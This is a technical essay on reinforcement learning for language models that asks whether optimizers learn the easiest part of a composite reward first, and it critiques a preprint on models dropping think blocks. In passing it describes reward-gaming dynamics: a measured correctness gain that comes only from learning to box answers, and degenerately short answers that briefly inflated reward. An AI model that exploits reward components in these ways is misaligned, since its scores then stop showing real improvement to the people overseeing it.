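# Do policy optimizers learn the simplest part of a reward first?

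## What does it mean to learn one part of a reward first?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, is often the sum of several checks. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained one of its reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems scored by fixed rules. The model received an accuracy reward when its final answer was right and a format reward when it put its reasoning between the tags that the instructions asked for. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight and trained the model on the total.

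Such a total is a composite reward: a single training score that combines several separately defined parts, usually as a weighted sum. Each part, such as format, correctness or length, is a reward component. With $n$ components, the score for one output is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where $r_k$ is what component $k$ pays and $w_k$ is the weight that the designer attaches to it.

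Many of the teams that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result kept its two reward components. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists accuracy plus format for Logic-RL, TinyZero, Skywork-OR1 and several others, accuracy plus length for Light-R1, and accuracy alone for MiMo. Some later rewards have more parts. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the reward for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, gives 2.0 for a correct answer. It adds 0.5 each for the required tags, a numeric answer and the expected structure, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. An output with a wrong answer that meets all the other conditions therefore receives 1.7 out of a possible 3.7.

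A model trained on that reward may soon produce many tidy outputs with wrong answers. This could be a stage on the way to 3.7 or the point where training stops. To tell which, we need to know something about how a score changes a model.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and policy optimization trains the model to make higher-scoring outputs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Given a prompt, the model writes an answer by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another at random from its distribution, so repeated attempts at the same prompt give different answers. A program scores each answer, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 training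 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question.

The direction and size of the shift depend on the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than the outputs it is up against. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive most current methods from one formula. Without the bookkeeping over individual tokens it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

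Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. This term is multiplied by the advantage $A$, so a positive advantage makes the output more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a zero advantage has no effect. Using advantages instead of raw rewards makes the update much less noisy. It does not change the average update, because probabilities must add up to one, so giving every output the same bonus cannot make them all more probable.

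Older methods train a second model to predict the score that an output has to beat. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, takes the comparison from the sampled answers themselves. It draws $G$ answers to one prompt, scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose that a model answers one maths question four times, and that format and correctness each pay 1 or 0 with equal weight.

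| Answer | Format | Correctness | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean total is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2/4, or about 0.71. Dividing each total's deviation from the mean by 0.71 gives the last column. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation, which turns 1.41 into 1.22 and changes nothing else here.) Answer A becomes more probable and answer D less probable. Answers B and C have the right format, but their totals equal the mean, so the update doesn't push their probabilities up or down.

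If we swap the two middle columns, three answers are correct and only answer A has the right format, but the totals are still 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages are the same. The update depends only on each answer's total, not on which checks it passed. Wang and colleagues also point out that GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, so the tags, the algebra and the filler words in answer A all get the same credit. Nothing in the algorithm ranks the components except the weights that the designer chose. If one component reliably improves before another, the cause has to lie in how the totals vary across the answers that the model happens to produce.

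Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects of its own. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in groups of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same advantages. When the other answer satisfies no components, an answer that satisfies two therefore gets no more credit than an answer that satisfies one. The paper's remedy is to normalise each component separately. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also gives larger advantages to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With a right-or-wrong reward and 16 samples, a single correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, while each correct answer in an even split has an advantage of 1. Some training recipes, including the one for the open model OLMo 3, omit the division.

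*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that when a reward only checks solutions, every advantage is zero if all of the samples in a group solve the problem or none do. The same happens with a composite reward when every answer has the same total score. For example, if four tidy but wrong answers each score 1, the reward doesn't push the model in any direction.

One force may still act on the model in that case. Many versions of policy optimization include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting output distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The objective is then

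$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this objective, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference copy carries a charge of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes that charge 0.0023, tiny next to a reward of 1. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model never paid for its drift over the whole run. OLMo 3 and Magistral, a reasoning model from the company Mistral, have no KL penalty at all. With a large $\beta$ the charge matters more, and a behaviour that the starting model rarely shows has to earn enough to cover it.

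### Three claims about easy and hard parts

The question of whether policy optimization learns the simplest part of a reward first comes, in this form, from *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, October 2025), a preprint that reports format experiments on several small language models. The preprint groups several findings under one principle, but they amount to three claims, each of which could be true while the other two are false.

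The order claim holds that the success rate of the easy component, meaning the share of outputs that satisfy it, rises before the success rate of the hard one. Supporting this claim requires logging each component's success rate separately throughout training and finding the same sequence in repeated runs. A curve of the total reward is not enough, as the swapped columns show. If 90% of outputs already satisfy the format rule before training, format will reach 95% first under almost any account of learning, so that observation is weak evidence for the claim. The order claim can also be true when both components are eventually learned. For example, format could reach 100% at step 200 and correctness could reach it at step 2,000.

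The tie claim is that when mutually exclusive options, such as answering directly and reasoning before answering, earn the same reward, training settles on the simpler one. The evidence for it would be the share of each option at the end of many runs in which the expected total rewards are equal. Equal format rewards don't guarantee this, because if the reward also depends on correctness and direct answers are wrong more often, the expected totals differ. In a real tie, a model loses no reward by dropping one option, since any mixture would earn the same. A convincing test would also vary how often the starting model uses each option; otherwise the result may only show that training favors whichever option was more common at the start.

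The stronger claim, the sacrifice claim, is that training permanently gives up a higher-reward option for a simpler one with a lower reward. Suppose that direct answers get a reward of 1 and reasoned answers get 4. If the share of direct answers rises to 90% by step 200 and reasoned answers then take over by step 800, the order claim is right about this run and the sacrifice claim is wrong. Supporting the sacrifice claim would require a run that stays at 1 and evidence that the model could have reached 4. Without that evidence, the model may never have produced a high-reward answer to learn from. One fairly direct test would start from a model that already gives reasoned answers and check whether training moves it away from them.

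It is hard to establish that a policy has settled for good, because every training run ends at some point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. A policy may appear to have settled only because of a setting like this one, which someone could still change.

The three claims also call for different responses from the reward's designer. If the optimizer merely learns the easy part first, the designer may only need to train for longer. If it settles on the unwanted option among equally rewarded ones, the designer can try raising the reward for the wanted option. If the sacrifice claim is true, raising that reward may not help, at least within the range of rewards for which the claim holds.

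### Four meanings of "simple"

All three claims rank the components from simple to hard, and the word "simple" covers several different properties.

It can mean that the output is short. An answer without reasoning takes fewer tokens than an answer with reasoning.

Learning one part of a reward first can mean that the part has a high initial success rate, meaning many outputs satisfy it before training on it begins. This rate depends on the model and the prompts.

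The simplest part of a reward can mean the part that most reliably rewards the behavior it targets. An output with the right tags always gets the format point, whereas a careful chain of reasoning gets the correctness point only if it reaches the right number. The model may still get the format point rarely at the start of training, because it may hardly ever write the tags.

It can also mean that the rule has a short description, but such a rule can still be hard to satisfy. "The final answer equals the known solution" is a very short rule, and satisfying it may take pages of algebra. The relevant length would be that of a procedure for satisfying the rule, and no short procedure exists for correctness.

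Sanyal and colleagues use more than one of these. They rank their formats by how much structure each requires, which is closest to the length of the rule. But they explain their results by contrasting a stable signal from the format reward with a high-variance signal from correctness, which concerns how reliably a behavior is rewarded. The length of the output is separate from both. In their experiment with mutually exclusive formats, the "easy" format accepts any output that ends with a boxed answer, even if a page of prose comes before the box.

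Liu and colleagues' experiments on tool calling, in which a model must issue correct commands to outside software, show that which part of a reward is simpler can depend on what "simple" means. The format rule asks for reasoning, tool calls and the final response, each inside its own tags and in a fixed order. The rule is short to state and following it is reliably rewarded, although it makes the output longer. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the correct format in 4.74% of cases, while its average accuracy on the tool-calling benchmark was 17.88%. The version with 3 billion parameters produced the correct format in 58.37% of cases, with an accuracy of 31.90%. Judged by initial success rate, correctness is the simpler component for the smaller model and format is the simpler one for the larger model, although the rule is the same. These figures only approximate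 the success rates at the first training step, because they are benchmark scores and the correctness reward in training gives partial credit, but the gap between format and accuracy is wide in both models.

The claim that the simplest part comes first therefore predicts one order for the smaller model if simplicity means a high initial success rate, and the reverse order if it means a short rule. Anyone testing the claim has to choose the measure before training starts, since calling a component simple because it rose first would make the claim true by definition. Initial success rate is the easiest of the four measures to fix in advance, by sampling the untrained model on the training prompts and counting the successes.

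## How can a reward be split into parts and the effect of each part measured?

Counting successes on each component before training gives its starting point. Repeating the count at every training step gives one curve per component, and these curves are the simplest record of the order in which the components are learned. This takes almost no extra computation, because the scoring program already has to compute every component before adding them up.

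### Logging each component

A plot of the mean reward from each component is misleading when the components have different maximum rewards. The GSM8K reward described above gives 2.0 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required tags. Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 20% while the share with the required tags rises from 50% to 80%. The mean reward then rises by 0.2 for correctness and 0.15 for tags. Correctness seems to improve faster on the plot, although the success rate for tags rose three times as much.

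Comparing success rates avoids this. If a component gives one score to outputs that satisfy it and a lower score to all others, its success rate can be found by subtracting the lower score from the mean score and dividing the result by the difference between the two scores. This calculation doesn't work with partial credit, because a mean of 0.5 could come from answers that are all half right or from a set in which half are fully right and the rest are wrong. The analyst then has to choose a threshold for success.

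Comparing when components are learned also requires a definition of "learned". A fixed level such as 80% favors the component that started closer to it. An alternative is the training step at which a component has covered half the distance from its own starting level to its own final level, but this rule also assigns a learning step to a component that rose only from 2% to 4%.

Even well-scaled curves show only what changed during training, not which parts of the reward caused the change. Suppose the correctness check reads only a number inside a box. At first, 20% of answers have a box and half of those are right, so measured correctness is 10%. The model then learns to box 90% of its answers, and half of those are still right, so measured correctness rises to 45% even though the mathematics hasn't improved.

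The log needs each component's spread within each prompt's answers as well as its mean. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers to it have a small standard deviation, even if their mean is far from the best possible. For example, a model that solves every problem half of the time has a correctness rate of 50% and plenty to learn from. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has the same rate, but correctness contributes no gradient.

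It also needs some measurements that the reward leaves out. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a project on training models not to give in to users who push for a wrong answer, the mean reward of the first GRPO run rose early and then collapsed. The early rise alone would have looked like success, but the answers had become degenerately short and the policy had drifted far from its reference copy. Setting a minimum answer length stabilized training.

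### Splitting the advantage

In GRPO, the advantage divides exactly into one share per component, because the group mean of a sum is the sum of the group means:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is what component $k$ pays for answer $i$, and $\bar r_k$ is its mean over the group. For the four answers to one maths question in the previous section, the shares are:

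| Answer | Share from format | Share from correctness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (both) | 0.35 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| B (format only) | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| C (format only) | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| D (neither) | −1.06 | −0.35 | −1.41 |

Answers B and C have zero advantage because the two components cancel out. Correctness contributes most of answer A's positive advantage, and format contributes most of answer D's negative advantage. An analyst can log these contributions throughout a run to see which component supplies most of the signal at each stage.

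The policy gradient can also be split by reward component. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a robotics method that estimates a separate advantage for each component, computes a policy gradient from each advantage and sums the gradients. In a language model, comparing the lengths and directions of these gradients would show whether the format reward moves the parameters more than the correctness reward does, and whether the two push the parameters in conflicting directions.

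This measure is closer to what the update responds to than any curve of success rates, but the shares are calculated afterwards and play no part in the update itself. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves the general case of the swapped-columns example, showing that the update depends only on the total reward. The shares also describe whole answers rather than individual tokens, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that this uniform credit reduces the gradient to a rank-2 structure (roughly, a combination of two directions), however many answers the group contains.

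Some language-model projects compute component advantages in order to change the training. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, follows Liu and colleagues in normalizing each component separately, then adds the results and normalizes again over the whole batch. It argues that otherwise a component with high variance can dominate the summed reward, even when the designer gave the others substantial weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that components which tend to move in opposite directions can shrink the shared standard deviation and so amplify noise into large advantages. Separate normalization puts the components on a similar scale, which may itself alter the learning order. Component advantages computed this way describe the run that used them and don't explain why an ordinary GRPO run learned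 one part first.

### A separate value estimate for each component

An advantage exists only once an answer has a score. Research on games and robots, where rewards arrive over many steps, developed ways to estimate what each component will pay later on. They rely on the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

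$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k^\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q_k^\pi$ counts only the payments of component $k$. Every term has to refer to the same policy, and much of the history of these methods turns on this condition.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent reports a Q-value for every possible action, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches the globally optimal policy if each subagent updates its Q-values using the action the whole agent takes next (an algorithm called Sarsa), but not if each uses the action with its own highest Q-value, as in Q-learning.

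Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that loss of optimality in exchange for faster learning. Their network has one output, or head, per component, and each head learns the value of acting optimally for its own component. In one test, an agent collects five fruits placed in any of ten locations on a grid. With one head per location, it learned considerably better than a standard deep Q-network with the same architecture, because each head only needs to track the agent and one location. The method also scored above human level in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

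These heads are an unreliable record of what an agent has learned. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained such an agent in a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure ends the episode, but after bumping into the wall the agent could in principle still fetch the gold and come back for the treasure. The gold head's value estimate for walking into the wall included that future gold, although the agent never went to get it. An analyst reading the heads would conclude that the agent was on its way to the gold.

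Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by choosing the next action with the highest total value across all components, then updating every component's estimate as if the agent will take that action. They proved that the estimates converge to the optimal policy's component values when a table stores a separate value for each state and action. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the two actions' component values. Suppose that swerving is worth 6 more than driving on for avoiding a crash, 1 more for fuel and 4 less for progress. The short explanation includes only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the loss, which here is the crash component alone. Repeating this comparison on copies of the agent saved at different stages of training would show when each component begins to determine the agent's choice in a given state.

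### Influence

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) plotted this over the course of training in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method, SAC-D, extends soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy network together with a Q-network and suits continuous actions such as motor forces. In SAC-D, the Q-network has one output per reward component, which estimates that component's value under the current policy. The method uses the weighted sum of these outputs to train the policy.

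The influence of a component measures how much the agent's next adjustment would change without it. Let $Q_{\neg k}$ be the weighted sum with component $k$ left out. Then

$$I_k(s) = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg k}(s,a) \rVert$$

Each gradient is the direction in which its sum would shift the action, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The two sums differ only by $w_k Q_k$, so the influence is $\lambda\,|w_k|\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_k(s,a) \rVert$, the step size times how steeply the component's weighted value changes with the action. A component that gives a high reward whatever the agent does has almost no influence. Dividing a component's influence by the sum of all components' influences gives its fractional influence, which can be compared between components.

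In a simulated lunar lander, averaged over ten training runs, the crash penalty had high influence at first and less later, while the landing reward had little influence in the earliest part of training. This is a kind of learning order, in which the lander learned to avoid crashing before the landing reward had much effect on its decisions.

The clearest example is a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling. Early in training, the penalty had more influence than the forward reward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it can get stuck standing still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight of the penalty at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 gradient steps, averaged across ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly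 more forward progress than robots trained with a constant weight. This improvement is much stronger evidence that the penalty was holding the robot back than the influence measurements alone.

Measuring a component's influence depends on accurate value estimates. In the lunar lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was coming, because the simulator waits many steps before it gives the reward and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Adding a feature that counts the time since the lander stopped moving reduced the typical prediction error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual returns from 0.521 to 0.996. Without that check, a flat curve for landing could have been mistaken for a sign that the agent had failed to learn that component.

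MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that component values are less closely linked to decisions in methods that optimize the policy with the rewards actually received. GRPO is such a method and has no Q-function, so measuring influence in a GRPO run would require an extra value network and a version of the metric for choices between tokens. If a whole answer counts as one action, its Q-value is its score and doesn't need to be estimated. Component estimates would be useful partway through an answer, for example to track the chance that a half-written solution will end in the right number.

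### Learning the split from data

All of these methods start from components that someone has named. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so the analyst must choose one. *TalkToAgent* (2025) leaves this choice to a language model, which it prompts to rewrite the reward code as a list of named components. Another model or person might split the same reward differently.

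*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tries to learn how to split a reward from the total alone. In the paper's example, an agent gets 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for bumping into a moving monster. Splitting the total $r$ into $r/2$ and $r/2$ doesn't separate the treasure reward from the monster penalty, because each half still depends on the agent, the monster and the treasure. If the agent first learned to find the treasure and later to dodge the monster, the curves for both halves would rise at both moments, so they wouldn't show which skill it learned first. Splitting $r$ into $r$ and 0 has the same problem, because the first part is still the whole reward. A less obvious mistake is to put the monster penalty and half of the treasure reward in one part and the other half of the treasure reward in the second. Both parts would then improve when the agent had learned only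 about the treasure.

RD2 excludes such splits with two requirements. Each part should depend on as little information about the state as possible, and each should use some information that the others don't. A network learns a mask for each part that selects which features it can use, and the parts have to add up to the observed reward. In the treasure game, one part used the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the other used those of the agent and the monster. The total reward was 0 both when the agent hit the treasure and the monster at once and when nothing happened. The network still predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster in the first case, compared with 0.11 and −0.15 in the second.

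A different criterion can produce a different split. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for parts that an agent can collect separately, so that a policy trained on one part collects little of the others. In an environment with four sources of reward, one run put all four into a single part, and another put three in one part and the fourth in another.

In language-model training, the designer has usually written down the reward's components, so they don't need to be recovered, but the analyst still has to decide how to group them. The GSM8K reward above has five small conditions besides correctness. If the analyst treats these as one format component that requires all five, format may be learned late. If they are plotted separately, some may come before correctness and others after it. Whether format comes first therefore depends partly on how the analyst groups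 the checks.

### Experiments that change the reward

Measuring the effect of a reward component requires changing it and training again. The basic experiment, called an ablation, removes one component from the total reward but still logs its score. If the share of tagged answers rises just as fast without the tag reward, that reward didn't cause the rise.

Removing the format component also changes which questions train the model, which complicates the comparison. If all the answers in a group are wrong but some have the right tags, the full reward produces an update and a correctness-only reward produces none. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales what remains of the reward. Runs also differ by chance, so a small shift in timing means little without several runs of each kind.

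Training on one component alone, from the same starting model, measures how fast the model learns it without competition. Suppose that format alone takes 100 steps to reach 80% and correctness alone takes 1,000. If the combined run shows the same two times, format came first simply because the model learns it faster. If correctness needs 3,000 steps in the combined run, something about the combination is slowing it down. The order is the same in both cases, and only the separate runs tell them apart. (Designers can also use such runs to decide which component to prioritize.)

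In a nested design, satisfying a harder component automatically satisfies the easier ones. Sanyal and colleagues used three formats. The easy one requires a boxed final answer, the medium one also requires answer tags around the response, and the hard one adds a separate block of reasoning before the answer. Each format satisfied adds the same amount of reward, so an output in the hard format receives three times as much as an output with only a box. This design can test the order claim and, if training stops early in the sequence, possibly the sacrifice claim. It can't test the tie claim, because the totals differ.

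Nesting also fixes part of the result in advance. An output that meets a harder format also meets every easier one, so the easy curve can never lie below the medium curve, nor the medium curve below the hard one. The easy format therefore reaches any given success rate first or at the same time, whatever the optimizer does. A stretch of training in which the easy curve rises while the medium curve stays flat would be informative. It is also useful to log the share of boxed answers that meet the medium format, since this share can rise or fall.

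The nesting must also hold in the code. Sanyal and colleagues describe the medium format as wrapping the entire response in answer tags, while the hard format puts the reasoning in a separate block. If the code enforced the medium rule literally, a response in the hard format would fail the medium check and lose that part of the reward. The formats are nested only if the medium check ignores the reasoning block.

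In an exclusive design, an output can satisfy only one of the options, such as answering directly or reasoning first. This design suits testing the tie claim when the expected total rewards are equal, and the sacrifice claim when the harder option earns more reward. It can't show whether a model would learn both parts of a reward if one output could satisfy both. Counting the outputs that satisfy neither option helps show where a gain came from. If direct answers rise from 30% to 60% while reasoned answers stay at 20%, the gain came from outputs that used to earn nothing, and training hasn't yet moved the model away from reasoning.

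## What happens when a language model may choose whether to think before it answers?

Many training setups require a language model to write its reasoning in a block marked with think tags and then its answer in a block marked with answer tags. Sanyal and colleagues relaxed this rule so that an answer block alone earned the same format reward as both blocks together. They report that models trained this way ended up producing only answer blocks. They call this the Cognitive Shortcut, and it is their first piece of evidence that policy optimization favors the easiest way to earn reward.

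The result would support the tie claim if both formats earned the same total reward, and the sacrifice claim if thinking earned more but the model still learned to skip it. Both readings assume that a model stops reasoning when it stops using a think block, which is doubtful.

### Models, algorithms and rewards

Sanyal and colleagues experimented on open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Yi-1.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A typical run took about 7.5 GPU hours and the whole project about 200, enough for roughly 27 runs across all models, algorithms and follow-up experiments. That left little compute for repeating runs with different random seeds.

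Sanyal and colleagues used GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++. GRPO and DAPO sampled five answers per prompt, while REINFORCE++ sampled one, so its advantages can't come from comparing answers to the same prompt. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and its published settings, as listed in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, include 16 samples per prompt, no KL penalty and several other changes. Sanyal and colleagues kept the KL penalty and adopted mainly one of those changes, a higher limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability (0.28 instead of 0.2). Agreement between their GRPO and DAPO runs is therefore more like repeating one experiment than testing two different algorithms.

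A correct answer earned 3 points, and a wrong or unreadable one lost 5. An accepted format earned 3 points, and any other format lost 4. This gives four possible totals:

| | Accepted format | Other format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | −9 |

If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $f$ the share of outputs in an accepted format, the mean reward is

$$\bar R = 8c + 7f - 9$$

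The strict version of the reward accepted only a think block followed by an answer block. The permissive version also accepted an answer block alone or outputs that alternated between thinking and answering.

The two versions also used different prompts. Under the strict prompt, the model had to think before responding. Under the permissive prompt, it could think if it was not comfortable answering, and go back to answering once it was confident. This wording presents answering as the default and thinking as a fallback, although Sanyal and colleagues regard it as neutral. It may have made answer-only outputs common before training began. The comparison also changes the prompt and the reward together. Training with the permissive prompt and the strict reward would have separated their effects.

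### The loss of accuracy

Strict training gave higher accuracy than permissive training in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4% after strict training and 85.5% after permissive training, and Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% and 86.4% respectively. Sanyal and colleagues call these results mixed in the table's caption but describe the loss from permissive training as consistent in the text. With three exceptions, the loss is common but not universal. They also give the Qwen gap as 7.1 points in the text, although the figures in the table differ by 6.9.

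The table omits the algorithm behind the scores, repeated runs, and the scores of the untrained models. Without repeated runs, it's unclear how much of a 6.9-point gap comes from chance differences between two training runs. It's also unclear whether permissive training made the models worse or strict training made them better, because the untrained scores are missing. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5 7B, without any of this training, scored 91.1% on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. The test conditions differ, but this figure suggests that strict training added little and that the permissive condition fell short of what the model could already do.

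The accuracy gap matters for the three claims because correctness is part of the reward. If every output has an accepted format, 92.4% accuracy earns 5.39 points on average and 85.5% earns 4.84. The permissive reward still rewarded think blocks. If using a think block raises accuracy, the permissively trained model lost about 0.55 points per question by dropping it, which counts as a small sacrifice under the sacrifice claim. If the gap comes from the prompt or from chance, the model lost nothing. Prompting this model to use a think block and measuring its accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

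Sanyal and colleagues' preprint has a single listed version, from October 22, 2025, and no replication of the experiment is known.

### Did the models stop reasoning?

The permissive reward doesn't restrict what goes inside the answer block, so a model can drop the think tags, write the same solution between answer tags and still get the full format reward.

Sanyal and colleagues print three pairs of outputs from a Qwen 7B model trained on a set of mathematics problems, and two of the three permissive outputs work through the problem inside the answer block. For a problem about the speeds of a ship and a river, the output defines a variable for the ship's speed and works towards a result. For a problem about an angle in a circle, it starts by finding the circle's area. The third permissive output, for a problem about four boys who buy a boat, contains only a number. All three permissive outputs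 reach a wrong answer and all three strict outputs reach a right one, but three hand-picked cases can't show how common either pattern is.

The accuracy scores are better evidence, because models that really answer without written reasoning do much worse on GSM8K. Besides *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) and *Chain of Draft* (2025) measured models both ways:

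| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 20.1% | 86.4% | *To CoT or not to CoT?* |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 39.1% | 96.1% | *To CoT or not to CoT?* |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 95.4% | *Chain of Draft* |
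| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 95.8% | *Chain of Draft* |

The permissively trained Qwen model scored 85.5%, 62 points above a model of the same family and size that answered directly and 21 points above the best direct-answer score in the table. It's much more likely that the model was still reasoning inside the answer block on most GSM8K questions than that it had learned to answer them directly. Training a model to answer directly could raise its score, but a rise from 23% to 85% would be remarkable.

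The rewards support the same conclusion. With the accuracies in the first row, a bare answer in an accepted format would earn −0.15 points on average and a reasoned one 5.29. A real switch to bare answers would have lowered the model's reward by more than 5 points per question, while moving the reasoning from one block to the other does not lower it.

Models often reason in writing even when nobody asks them to. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested this on GSM8K with diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in an order other than left to right. When the instructions specified only how the response should end, 96.4% of outputs still contained reasoning, with a median length of 277 tokens, and accuracy was at least 77.7%. When the instructions ruled out reasoning, the median fell to 4 tokens and accuracy was 45.7%. These models work differently from the ones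 Sanyal and colleagues trained, but the results show why the absence of a think tag is poor evidence that a model didn't reason.

If the model only moved its reasoning to another part of its response, the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training settled on the format with fewer tags when two formats earned equal format rewards. This still shows how training resolved a tie, but it provides little evidence about whether policy optimization discourages reasoning.

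Other projects have designed the choice so that skipping the think block means skipping the reasoning. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) reviews several of them, including AdaptThink, which trains a model to think on hard questions and answer easy ones directly. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a control token selects the mode, and in the non-thinking mode the model produces only the final answer. The model learns both modes from paired examples before reinforcement learning begins. That project also rewards short outputs, so it doesn't test what happens in a tie, but the same design without the length reward would be a good test.

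There is also some direct evidence that policy optimization can push a model towards thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The experiment sampled 20 responses to each of 256 questions, split them into groups of five and discarded the groups in which every response had the same reward. A single GRPO update then moved the model's internal activations by 0.0075 in the direction associated with thinking. Updates that used only the correct responses or only the wrong ones moved them the same way, by 0.0072 and 0.0057. An optimizer with a built-in bias towards less thinking should have moved them the other way, although one update is a tiny part of a training run and the experiment measured activations rather than written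 text.

### The KL experiment

Sanyal and colleagues next asked how far a model has to move from its starting behavior to find the shortcut. They trained two models with the permissive reward and identical settings except for the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, which was 0.1 in one run and 0.3 in the other. The model with the weaker penalty moved further from its reference copy, reached a higher reward and wrote shorter outputs than the other model. In a separate run with Qwen-2.5 7B and GRPO, the KL divergence rose sharply around step 600, and then the reward jumped and the outputs became much shorter.

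They conclude that the trained model can discover the shortcut because it is free to move away from the starting model. They attribute the jump in reward to the steadier signal from format rather than to better answers.

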